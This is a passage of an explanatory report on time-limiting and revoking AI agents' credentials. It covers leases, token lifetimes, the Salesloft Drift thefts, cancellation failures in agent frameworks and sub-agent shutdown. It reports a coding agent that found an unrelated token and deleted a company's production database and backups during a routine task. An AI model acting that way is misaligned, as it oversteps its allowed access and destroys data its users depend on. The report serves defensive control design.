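where *L* is the lease, *s* is the interval between clean-up runs and *d* is the time that deletion takes. With a two-hour lease, hourly runs and five minutes for deletion, a server could last three hours and five minutes. The extra time hardly matters for one small server. At the average rate in the DN42 incident, it would have added up to $295 to the bill.

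Untagged resources are harder to deal with, because they were probably created without the broker. In an old account that many teams share, some of them will be important, so the program can't safely delete them all. InfoQ recommends running each agent workload in its own account, so that administrators can block expensive server types there without affecting anyone else. This would also help with clean-up, since anything untagged there almost certainly came from the agent.

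*AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) presents an AI agent that searches an AWS account for idle and untagged resources and writes the commands to clean them up. A person should read those commands before running them, because an idle server may be an emergency spare that the agent could easily mistake for waste. Cloud tags also don't cover the password inside the database or a webhook at another company, so the clean-up program needs the broker's records as well.

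The clean-up program should have its own identity, so that it still works after the agent's access has expired or been revoked. This identity needs permission to list and delete resources, but not to create them or read the data in them. The agent shouldn't be able to edit tags, because it could then mark a production server as expired and the clean-up program would delete it.

This gives a program permanent permission to delete things, the sort of standing access that security teams try to eliminate. The company can make it safer by restricting the program to resources that the broker created and whose leases have ended, and by requiring a person to approve any run that would delete more than, say, ten of them.

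### When clean-up destroys something useful

The main objection to automatic deletion is that it will sometimes remove things people need. In *EC2 Instances Killed by HEX Verdandi* (2025), a question on AWS's support forum, a user reports losing 29 production servers to an automated role in one week, along with 244 in another environment. Batch jobs sometimes failed after losing three servers in a row, and the user didn't know why. The role may have had some purpose other than clean-up, but a clean-up tool that deleted servers still in use would cause the same disruption.

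In the database move, the copy might be only 80% done at 16:00. Deleting the server then would force the company to restart the copy, and would also destroy the only list of rows that failed to copy if that list was on the server's disk. The company can reduce this risk by warning the owner first, suspending the resource before deleting it, and letting the owner renew the lease.

| Time | Server | Database password | Nightly job |
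|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:30 | Warn the owner | Warn the owner | Warn the owner |
| Monday 16:00 | Stop it, but keep the disk | Disable it | Pause it |
| The following Monday, 16:00 | Delete the server and the disk | Delete it | Delete it |

If the owner sees the warning at 15:30 and knows the copy is running late, they can renew the server and the password for another hour. If they miss the warning, the copy stops, but the rows already in the new database and the files on the server's disk remain.

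Suspension works better for some leftovers than for others. Disabling a password removes most of the danger immediately and takes a minute to undo, so there is little reason to wait. Stopping a server erases whatever is in its memory, so the warning matters more. Deleting a disk may be irreversible, and keeping a small one for another week costs little, so the company can wait. The waiting period should be longer than the owner is likely to be away, so three days might be too short over a long weekend.

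The named owner, not the agent, should have the right to renew a server, because the agent could otherwise keep it indefinitely. The owner may leave the company, so the record should also name a second person or a team. An owner who gets twenty warnings a week may start renewing everything without looking, and a maximum total life of perhaps a month would limit the damage. If nobody answers a warning, the server stops. This is a nuisance if somebody still needs it, but that person will notice and can start it again.

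## How long a permission should last

A company that puts leases on everything its agent creates must still decide how long each lease lasts. For Monday's move, the database password could last fifteen minutes, two hours or two days. A short lifetime may interrupt the copy, while a long one gives anyone who steals the password more time to use it.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which someone can still use a stolen or misused credential. Let *T* be the credential's lifetime and *a* its age when the thief gets it, so that it expires *T − a* later. Let *d* be the time from the theft until somebody notices, and *r* the further time until every system refuses the credential. Misuse ends at expiry or revocation, whichever comes first, so it lasts at most

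**W = min(T − a, d + r)**

Suppose the company takes 24 hours in total to notice a theft and revoke the credential. A thief who takes a one-hour token at a random moment has 30 minutes on average, because the token always expires before the company reacts. With a 90-day key, expiry comes first only if the theft falls on the last day of the key's life, a chance of 1 in 90. The thief then gets 12 hours on average, and otherwise the full 24:

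**(89/90) × 24 + (1/90) × 12 ≈ 23.9 hours**

If nobody ever notices, only expiry ends the misuse, and the 90-day key gives the thief 45 days on average.

| Lifetime | Average window if the company reacts in 24 hours | Average window if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 7 days | 22.3 hours | 3.5 days |
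| 90 days | 23.9 hours | 45 days |
| No expiry | 24 hours | No limit |

Cutting a permission's lifetime from 90 days to a week shortens a thief's access by only about an hour and a half if the company notices the theft, but by more than 41 days if it doesn't. A lifetime much longer than the company's reaction time therefore helps mostly with thefts that nobody notices. To make a real difference to thefts the company does notice, the lifetime has to be shorter than the reaction time.

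The averages assume that the thief steals a credential only once, at a random moment. A thief who is watching when the agent creates the password can use it for its whole lifetime, and one who can still read where the agent keeps its tokens can take the next token too. The thief may also create a new credential before the stolen one expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a token may not end access through another token created with it. In the database move, a thief with the agent's right to create accounts would need perhaps a minute to make a second password that never expires.

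### When the thief can renew

A thief who takes a refresh token can keep renewing access. In its January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, the IETF warns that refresh tokens attract attackers because they represent the full scope of a client's access. If a refresh token is stolen, *T* in the formula must be the lifetime of that token, or of the underlying permission if that ends sooner. A one-hour access token with a 90-day refresh token then has the same exposure window as a 90-day key.

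One defence is *rotation*, in which the server issues a new refresh token at every exchange and cancels the old one. If the agent and a thief hold the same refresh token, whichever uses it second presents a cancelled token. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token, and the agent has to get permission again. An agent that renews every hour would expose most thefts within about an hour.

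Rotation works less well once the agent has finished. If the agent stops at 15:10, a thief who copied its last refresh token can keep renewing without causing a conflict. The company should therefore revoke the refresh token when the job ends, even if the access token has only minutes left.

The server can also tie a refresh token to a cryptographic key held by the agent's software, so a copy of the token is useless without the key. The IETF requires either rotation or this kind of binding for public clients, which are programs that can't keep their own credentials secret. It also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of disuse and lets the server choose how long that period is. This timeout wouldn't stop a thief who keeps using a stolen token.

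Just-in-time access has a similar weak point, because an agent needs a credential to request its short-lived ones. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this first credential prove only which program is asking. The system should then check the user, the policy and the proposed call before deciding on each request. Otherwise, a thief who takes the first credential can get all the others.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

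In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many companies. The tokens came from Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft that answers visitors on its customers' websites. These customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the report on the thefts from Google's threat intelligence group. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of events timed to the second. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the intrusion back to March.

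| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder gets into Salesloft's code repositories, and afterwards takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment |
| 8 August | The known thefts from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 9 August | The thief uses tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a few Google accounts |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
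| 17 August, 11:11 | The thief exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief had the email tokens too |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. For the whole campaign, *d + r* was about 12 days. The email tokens may have worked for longer, because Google apparently revoked them only around 28 August, 19 days after the thief used them.

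Expiry probably did little to shorten these periods. According to Jotform's *Understanding Refresh Tokens in Salesforce*, Salesforce refresh tokens stay valid by default until someone revokes them. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a compromised session lasts. But according to Salesforce's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Flow*, this timeout ends only the access token, and the refresh token can then be used to get a new one. A one-hour timeout would therefore do little to hinder a thief who had both tokens.

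A 15-minute token with no refresh token would still have lasted long enough for the export from Cloudflare, but it would have made the preparation harder. The thief spent more than four days exploring the account and checking its limits before taking anything in bulk, and with such a short token might have had to hurry or steal a new one each time one expired. Stealing more was probably easy while the thief remained in Drift's systems. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had opened the way to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

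Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. Four and a half days passed between the thief's first login and the export. If the thief had stolen a one-week credential just before that login, at a random point in the credential's week, there is about a 35% chance it would still have worked for the export. But a thief who knew about the weekly change could have exported the data on the first day.

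The stolen data was still dangerous after Drift's tokens were revoked, because it contained other credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues saw the thief search stolen data for cloud access keys and passwords. Each of these credentials has its own lifetime, and its exposure window starts when the thief finds it.

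### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent can also misuse a credential that nobody has stolen. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored on it.

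PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect cars. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the missing data.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that PocketOS's services use. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it "a long-lived token on disk" with access to everything in the account. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives the token's age. PocketOS may still have needed the token for occasional domain changes, but the agent's task that Friday had nothing to do with domains.

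| Limit | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Two-hour limit on the agent's session | Probably none, since the call took seconds |
| One-hour lifetime for the token | Prevents it, unless someone created the token within the last hour |
| 90-day lifetime for the token | Depends on the token's age |
| Token that ends when the domain change is complete | Prevents it if that change was already complete |
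| Token that works only for domains | Prevents it, whatever the token's age |
| 48 hours before a deletion becomes final | Allows the call, but PocketOS can undo it |

A short lifetime would have helped here mainly because the agent found an old token, which would already have expired. If Crane had given the same agent a new one-hour token to change a domain, with the same access to everything, the agent would still have had 400 times as long as it needed for the deletion.

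Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly a customer could have scoped the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, which can be narrowed to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Even a token limited to the production environment might have allowed the deletion, because it wouldn't have restricted which operations could be performed there. Only Railway's OAuth option, meant for outside applications, offers finer permissions.

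Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway responded by extending this to its API. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough.

### Limits on number, value and reversibility

The harm an agent can do depends on how much it can do in the time available. If it can take at most *λ* actions an hour and *N* in total, and each can do at most *v* of harm, then during a window *W*

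**harm ≤ v × min(N, λW)**

Shortening the window reduces only *λW*. This helps against an agent that issues improper refunds all afternoon, since halving the window roughly halves the number of refunds. It does little against a single action with a very high *v*, such as deleting a database. The theft from Cloudflare was also essentially one action, a bulk export job, so even a limit of one job an hour would have allowed it. A limit on the number of records per job would have worked better.

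For the database move, the company could let the agent read each customer record twice, once to copy it and once to compare it, with some allowance for retries. If the table has 100,000 rows, 250,000 reads should be enough. The company could also forbid deletions from the old table. The cap on reads would stop an agent from exporting the table repeatedly, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending its one legitimate copy to the wrong place.

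The company can loosen its other limits on actions it can undo. If it can undo an action for a period *u*, it can reverse most of the harm from a mistake as long as the time *d* it takes to notice the mistake is shorter than *u*. A 48-hour undo period would cover a mistake that takes a day to discover. But nobody can undo the copying of a customer list, so access to confidential data needs a tight limit on amount or time, even where deletions have a long undo period.

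### What renewals cost

A task that takes *H* hours with tokens that last *T* hours needs *H/T − 1* renewals, rounded up. An eight-hour task on 15-minute tokens uses 32 tokens and needs 31 renewals. With one-hour tokens it needs seven.

The work may stop if a renewal fails. If each renewal succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the agent tries each one only once, it has a 73% chance of completing all 31. At a 99.9% success rate, that chance is 97%. An agent can recover from most short failures by starting to renew after ten minutes, which leaves it five minutes to try again.

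When renewal fails, someone may have to repair the connection by hand. In *Retool token expires and doesn't auto-refresh tokens causing resource disconnection*, a support forum question, a user reports that Salesforce kept invalidating a refresh token, typically after about a week, even though the user had set it to last until revoked. Each time, production work suffered until somebody logged in again.

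Software vendors give customers conflicting advice about how long refresh tokens should last. Replit, whose product includes an AI coding agent, tells customers to make their Salesforce refresh tokens valid until revoked so that connections don't expire. Gainsight's *‘What Can I Do Today?’* calls shorter refresh-token lifetimes one of the most effective ways to reduce risk, and says the company is enforcing them for its own Salesforce connection. Replit's advice is understandable, because customers complain when a connection breaks, but a vendor may never hear about a token that stayed valid too long.

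If a person had to approve all 31 renewals, they would see a nearly identical request every 15 minutes throughout the working day and would probably stop reading them. In a survey by the security company Rubrik, reported by Information Age, around 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders said agents required more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency. Rubrik has an interest in that answer, and the question was about oversight in general, but the result is consistent with the concern that frequent approvals are a burden.

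Companies often remove permission prompts. Three months after the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced a plugin for xAI's coding agent that automatically approves Railway commands and API calls so that permission requests don't interrupt the agent. Railway's deletions now have an undo period, which makes automatic approval less risky, but it wouldn't help if an approved command exposed a password.

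If the issuer renews every token on request, short lifetimes still protect against a thief who copied only an access token. But 15-minute tokens are no better than a permanent key against an agent that is working on the wrong thing, because nobody decides at each renewal whether the agent should continue.

There are several workable compromises:

- The issuer can renew automatically only while certain facts hold. For the database move, it could check that the job is still open, that the agent has stayed under its limit on reads, and that nobody has raised an alarm.
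- A person can approve a longer period within which the short tokens renew automatically. If a person approves each two-hour block of an eight-hour task after the first, 28 of the 31 renewals are automatic and three need a decision.
- The company can give longer lifetimes to tokens that allow only harmless operations, and reserve short ones for writing, deleting or reading confidential data.
- It can bind tokens to the agent's software, which makes a copied token useless and a longer lifetime less risky. This doesn't restrain the agent itself.

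The second of these seems best for a long task, provided that the request for approval gives the person enough information to judge. A request that shows how many rows the agent has copied and what it has created since the last approval is more useful than a button marked "continue".

### Short-lived certificates or revocation lists

Engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s about digital certificates. A certificate is a signed statement, with an expiry date, about a cryptographic key, for example that the key's holder works for a certain company. If the employee leaves before that date, the company can put the certificate on a revocation list. The company publishes a new list at intervals, and anyone who relies on its certificates has to download the latest one.

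In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that the lists were unnecessary in most cases. He reasoned that whoever accepts a certificate bears the risk of a mistake and should therefore decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, a badge checker at the door of a sensitive room may want proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list can't provide. Rivest proposed that the employee get a new certificate and present it, so that the checker doesn't have to download a list or remember anything between visits.

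Rivest also proposed a certificate with three phases. The issuer first guarantees the statement, then considers it probably true, and finally lets it expire. Someone with little at stake can accept a certificate in the probable phase, and anyone else can ask for a new one. The company could apply this to a grant that starts at 14:00, is guaranteed until 14:15, and expires at 16:00. The new database could accept ordinary inserts for the full two hours but require a token less than 15 minutes old for any deletion. An agent that only copies rows would then need no renewals.

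The database doesn't check for revocation while the guarantee lasts, so if the company discovers at 14:03 that the agent is following hostile instructions, a token guaranteed until 14:15 will keep working for another 12 minutes. Checking a current revocation list could stop it sooner.

Defenders of revocation lists thought Rivest had dismissed the lists too quickly. McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, used case studies to argue that lists are the most efficient way to distribute news of revocations in some environments. Naor and Nissim, in *Certificate Revocation and Certificate Update* (1998), had already stored the lists in a data structure that made them much more efficient to check and update. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, argued that a flawed understanding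 of revocation had made the schemes unnecessarily costly, complex and confusing.

In the exposure formula, short-lived certificates reduce *T* and better lists reduce *r*. The two approaches work best together. But short lifetimes require an issuer that is always available. If agents hold 15-minute tokens and the issuer is down for 20 minutes, they all stop.

Rivest treated stolen keys as a separate problem. A new certificate confirming that Alice works for the company would still be true if a thief had Alice's key, so demanding recent certificates wouldn't expose the theft. Rivest proposed a "suicide bureau" to collect reports of compromised keys and certify that it had received no report about a particular key. But nobody can report a theft until someone notices it. Refresh tokens have the same weakness, since a successful renewal shows that the permission still stands but may not show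 anything about who is using it.

### Choosing a duration

Current advice differs greatly from common defaults. WorkOS, which sells login software, has collected the token lifetimes of several large providers, including Slack and GitHub.

| Source of the lifetime | Credential | Lifetime | Average exposure if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's advice for agents | Temporary cloud credentials | 15 to 60 minutes | 7.5 to 30 minutes |
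| Slack, with rotation switched on | Access token | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Cloudflare's practice since the Drift theft | Secrets for connected services | 1 week | 3.5 days |
| GitHub's OAuth apps | Access token | No fixed limit, but ends after a year without use | No limit while in use |
| Salesforce's default | Refresh token | Until someone revokes it | No limit |

The figure for Slack assumes that the thief has no refresh token. Standards for communication between agents don't settle how long a permission should last either. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol as using short-lived tokens. But *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that the protocol sets no strict expiry for sensitive operations, so an attacker could store a leaked token and reuse it.

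A simple model gives some idea of how the right lifetime varies. Let *c* be the cost of one renewal, *q* the chance of a theft in any hour, and *h* the harm a thief does per hour. Renewals then cost *c/T* an hour. If expiry always comes before revocation, thefts cost *qhT/2* an hour on average. The total is lowest when

**T = √(2c / qh)**

If the potential harm is four times as great, the best lifetime is half as long. If human approval costs 10,000 times as much as automatic renewal, the best interval is 100 times as long, or about 25 hours instead of 15 minutes. This supports combining frequent automatic renewals with occasional human approvals. The model is too crude to give a company an exact number, because few companies can estimate *q*, and PocketOS shows that harm doesn't always build up steadily.

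For Monday's move, 15-minute access tokens that renew automatically until 16:00 would be reasonable, with a person's approval required for any time after that. A 15-minute limit works less well for the temporary server's password, because a 40-minute copy would either keep running on its open connection after the password expired or be cut off partway through. The company could let the password last the full two hours and limit it to inserts, or copy the rows in ten-minute batches with a new login for each.

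## What can still happen after the deadline

Suppose the company sets a 16:00 limit and the database move runs late. At 16:00, the agent's access token expires, the host ends the agent's program, and the dashboard lists the task as cancelled. Rows in the new database can still change at 16:01, 16:45 or 02:00 the next day. These changes are called late effects, which are actions that take effect after the deadline or stop order that should have prevented them.

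### Monday after 16:00

| Before 16:00 | Late effect | Why the deadline misses it |
|---|---|---|
| At 15:59:50 the agent asks the database to insert a batch of rows | The rows appear at 16:00:20 | The database checked the token when the request arrived |
| At 15:58 the agent puts a message in a queue, asking for another attempt at 300 failed rows | A worker program writes them at 16:10 | The worker logs in with its own password |
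| At 15:50 the sub-agent gets a one-hour token for correcting mismatched rows | It makes corrections until 16:50 | The token has its own expiry time |
| At 14:20 the agent schedules the nightly copy | The copy runs on Tuesday at 02:00 | The scheduler doesn't check whether the agent still has permission |

The agent did nothing wrong in any of these cases. It had permission when it started each piece of work, and the work then continued without further action from the agent.

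The company can set an earlier deadline for starting inserts. If no insert takes longer than *m* minutes, the database can refuse new ones from *m* minutes before 16:00. With ten-minute batches, the last one could start at 15:50. This wastes a few minutes and depends on a good estimate of *m*. It also has no effect on the queue, the sub-agent or the scheduler.

### What each kind of stop reaches

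"Stopping the agent" can mean ending its process, cancelling its task, letting its token expire, or blocking its actions at the system that would carry them out.

Ending the process stops only one program on one machine, and cancelling a task only requests that it stop. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang point out that both the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol treat cancellation as cooperative. A successful reply means that the other side accepted the request or tried to act on it, but the underlying work may still be running. After a token expires, systems refuse new requests that carry it, but the expiry doesn't cancel requests they have already accepted.

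To keep a write from taking effect once its grant is no longer valid, the database has to check the grant immediately before writing the row.

| Kind of stop | Insert in progress | Queued message | Sub-agent | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | May continue | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Cancel the task | Stops if the tool cooperates | Usually continues | Stops if the request reaches it and it complies | Usually continues |
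| Let the agent's token expire | Continues | Continues | Continues until its own token expires | Continues |
| Block writes under Monday's grant at the database | Stops if the check comes just before the write | Stops | Stops | Stops |

A block at the database would even cover writes from the temporary server, which bypasses any gateway placed in front of the agent. But the database has to be able to match each write to a grant. The queue worker probably uses the same password for many tasks, so the message has to include an identifier for Monday's grant, and the worker has to pass it on. Without the identifier, the database can either accept everything from the worker or refuse everything, including work unrelated to the move.

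*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term *effect frontier* for the last point at which a system can prevent an action. If the system checks permission only before that point, the action can go ahead after the permission has ended. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this on Kafka and NATS, which pass messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Each test paused a piece of work just after the system had authorised it, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the system to signal that this was complete, and then released the paused work.

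| System | What the test withdrew | Late effects as shipped | Late effects after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka | Permission to write | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NATS | All stored messages | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Kubernetes | Permission to create an object | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Every system behaved as specified. In Kafka, every server had applied the change, but one request had already passed the check. NATS correctly reported that no messages were stored or pending, because it had already handed the last one to a program that was about to act on it.

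For Kubernetes, the repair was a second check just before the system saved the object. For Kafka and NATS, it was to delay the completion signal until earlier work had finished. The old write can therefore still happen in those two systems, but only before they signal completion. Legitimate work finished in every trial. Santos-Grueiro paused the requests at the worst possible moment, so the results show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often they do.

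An agent's tools may also lack a control that the underlying service offers. GitHub's interface can refuse to merge code that has changed since somebody reviewed it, but the agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested has no such option. In a wider check of 20 operations, ordinary programming libraries preserved the relevant control in all 20, while the agent tools fully preserved it in only 11.

### Khan's tests of six frameworks

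Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that runs the model's tool calls and offers functions for cancelling a run or setting a timeout. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether those functions prevent effects after a cancellation or timeout in six open-source frameworks.

The tests used no language model because they concern the framework's own code. Khan wrote the smallest program that could show each failure, with ordinary functions as the steps and a log entry as the effect. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure. For cancellation, it was a failure if the effect appeared in the log after the program that started the run was notified that the run had been cancelled. For timeouts, it was a failure if the effect occurred after the framework reported that time was up. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

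| Framework | Cancelling a tool on a worker thread | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Stops | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | Stops |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stops | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stops | Stops asynchronous tools, and refuses to set a timeout on others |
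| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | The caller waits past the deadline while the effect lands |
| LangGraph.js | Doesn't apply | Late effect | Late effect |

The difference between the two cancellation columns comes from how Python runs code. An asynchronous function regularly hands control back to the framework, which can stop it at those points. A blocking function on a worker thread doesn't, so the framework can stop waiting for it but can't interrupt it. Rewriting a tool from one style to the other could therefore change whether "cancel" works, even if the cancellation code stays the same. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, even asynchronous work continued after the cancellation.

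Developers using OpenAI's framework can't attach its built-in timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt. This is inconvenient, but they discover the problem while writing the program, before an agent is working to a real deadline.

CrewAI reports a timeout only after the work has finished. If the company set a limit of 16:00 and the copy ran until 16:20, the calling program would receive a timeout error at 16:20, even though the copy had succeeded. Someone who saw the error might assume the copy had failed and run it again.

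LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. Their late effects show what happens when a developer adds a time limit in the usual way, which is not quite the same as a built-in timeout failing.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that developers might choose as a more robust alternative. Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to a job's progress signals, so a blocking job that sent no signals finished its work after the cancellation. The same job stopped when it sent regular signals. A job that overran its time limit also took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so a careful developer could plan for them.

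These programs were minimal, and they show that the failures exist but not how common they are. Khan also collected 13 incidents from public issue trackers, including real cancellation failures. Khan ranks late effects after a cancellation or timeout below some other failures in the study because each late effect involves only one action in progress. In the database move, though, that action could be a forty-minute copy.

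Khan proposes a separate program that must approve every effect and refuses any from a cancelled run. When every effect went through it, the program blocked all the failures in the study and added about a millisecond per write.

### A sub-agent's token

The sub-agent's late corrections are the easiest of the four to prevent, because whoever issues its token can limit the lifetime in advance. A sub-agent's permission should never outlast its parent's. If the parent's permission ends at *e* and the issuer creates a token at time *t* with a normal lifetime of *L*, the token should expire at

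**min(e, t + L)**

A one-hour token issued to a sub-agent at 15:50 under a 16:00 limit lasts ten minutes. If the sub-agent starts a helper at 15:55 and requests thirty minutes for it, the helper gets five minutes.

Several recent designs include this rule but apply it differently. Under *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, a delegation that extends the expiry fails the cryptographic check. The agent's software would have to request ten minutes itself, because a request for an hour produces a useless token. In *AIP*, a short-lived sub-agent's token is meant to last only minutes, and by default a chain can contain at most three delegations. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) likewise requires a sub-agent's mandate to be a subset of its parent's, including in expiry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) computes an agent's authority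 as the unexpired permissions shared by everyone along the chain, so a one-hour token issued by mistake at 15:50 grants no authority after 16:00.

All of this assumes the company keeps to its planned deadline. If it stops the agent at 15:20 because of a hostile instruction, a sub-agent with a token valid until 16:00 can keep working for another 40 minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running "invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervisor has ended, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. But a sub-agent can miss the signal. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of a descendant that is offline when its ancestor loses permission and later presents a stored grant. In their design, the system that carries out an action checks the agent's whole line of ancestors for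 revocations, so the descendant doesn't need to receive a message.

It can also be unclear which agents should stop. Suppose the sub-agent also compares tables for the finance department, under a separate grant. If the company shuts down everything below the migration agent, finance loses its helper. If it shuts down only agents on its own systems, it may miss one that the sub-agent started at another company. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule for the case where any one valid delegation is enough to authorise an agent. Let *reach(G)* be all the agents that some original grant reaches through the delegations in *G*. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should then stop

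**reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The finance department's helper isn't among them, because it still has authority through its other delegation.

Liu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of workflow and input, and 13 included a shared agent, meaning one with more than one parent. They warn against handling withdrawals one at a time. If the company and the finance department both withdraw at 16:00, a system that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other delegation still in place each time and lets the sub-agent continue.

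### Credentials that need a sign of life

A company can avoid sending stop signals by making the sub-agent's credential depend on regular messages from its parent. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), the parent signs a short message, called a *heartbeat*, every few seconds, and the sub-agent must include a recent one whenever it proves its identity. The database checks the signature with a stored copy of the parent's public key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so the check works even when the database can't reach the company's central systems.

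When the parent stops, no new heartbeats appear and the old ones soon become too old. The sub-agent, and anything below it, loses access within

**W_max + Δ + ε**

*W_max* is the maximum age the database accepts, *Δ* is the interval between heartbeats, and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the database's. With the recommended interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the bound is 40 seconds plus *ε*.

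The extra interval comes from rounding. Each heartbeat is labelled with its ten-second slot, and the database accepts it during that slot and the next three. If the company stops the parent agent at 15:20:01, the parent's last heartbeat belongs to the slot that began at 15:20:00, so the sub-agent can use it until 15:20:40. In a test with these settings, access lasted up to 39.2 seconds.

Deochake also tested five agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. After Deochake killed their parent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats set to give a 20-second bound, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none afterwards. This is much better, but 48 calls could still do a lot of damage. At the same rate, the recommended settings would allow about 160 calls.

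Shorter limits reduce that number but make the system more sensitive to network problems. When a simulated network lost 10% of heartbeats, the database refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts when the maximum age was 30 seconds and 1.11% when it was 10 seconds. If the parent loses its connection entirely, all of its sub-agents stop, even though nobody wanted them to. A parent can prepare heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but its sub-agents can then use them to keep working after the parent has stopped.

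Like an automatic lease renewal, a heartbeat shows that the parent is running but not whether it should be. Deochake suggests giving the tokens a long expiry, such as 24 hours, and relying on heartbeats to set the effective limit. For the database move, it would be safer to keep the 16:00 expiry and use heartbeats to stop earlier. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can also produce heartbeats indefinitely, so the company would have to tell every system to reject that key.

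### Clocks that disagree

A deadline of 16:00 is only as exact as the clock used to enforce it. A database whose clock is three minutes slow accepts an expired token until 16:03, and one whose clock is three minutes fast cuts the agent off at 15:57. As with leases, a company that needs a firm limit can set the expiry earlier by the largest clock error it expects.

Clock error is usually tiny. According to Deochake, ordinary network synchronisation keeps it under a tenth of a second, and an uncorrected clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day. After a month without synchronisation, a machine's clock could be about 50 seconds out, which is longer than the 40-second bound for heartbeats. In Deochake's tests, a database clock that ran 30 seconds slow extended the sub-agent's access after a stop from 40 seconds to 70. A clock more than 30 seconds fast rejects even new heartbeats, which interrupts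 the work.

Clock differences also make it hard to tell which of two events on different machines happened first. If the company's log records a stop at 16:00:00.0 and the database records an insert at 15:59:59.9, the insert may still have happened later. A procedure for stopping work across several systems should therefore not rely on comparing timestamps from different machines.

### Showing that a grant is finished

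*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* sets out such a procedure. Its goal is *root-scoped quiescence*, a state in which one original grant, the root, can no longer cause any new protected action. Work under other grants may continue. For the database move, the root is Monday's approval, and the permissions of the sub-agent, the password and the nightly job derive from it.

At the cut, a central ledger permanently marks the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or widen a permission under it. The ledger also fixes the lists of systems that need checking and messages sent under the grant before the cut. The cut doesn't stop work that already has permission, so the insert from 15:59:50 can still succeed.

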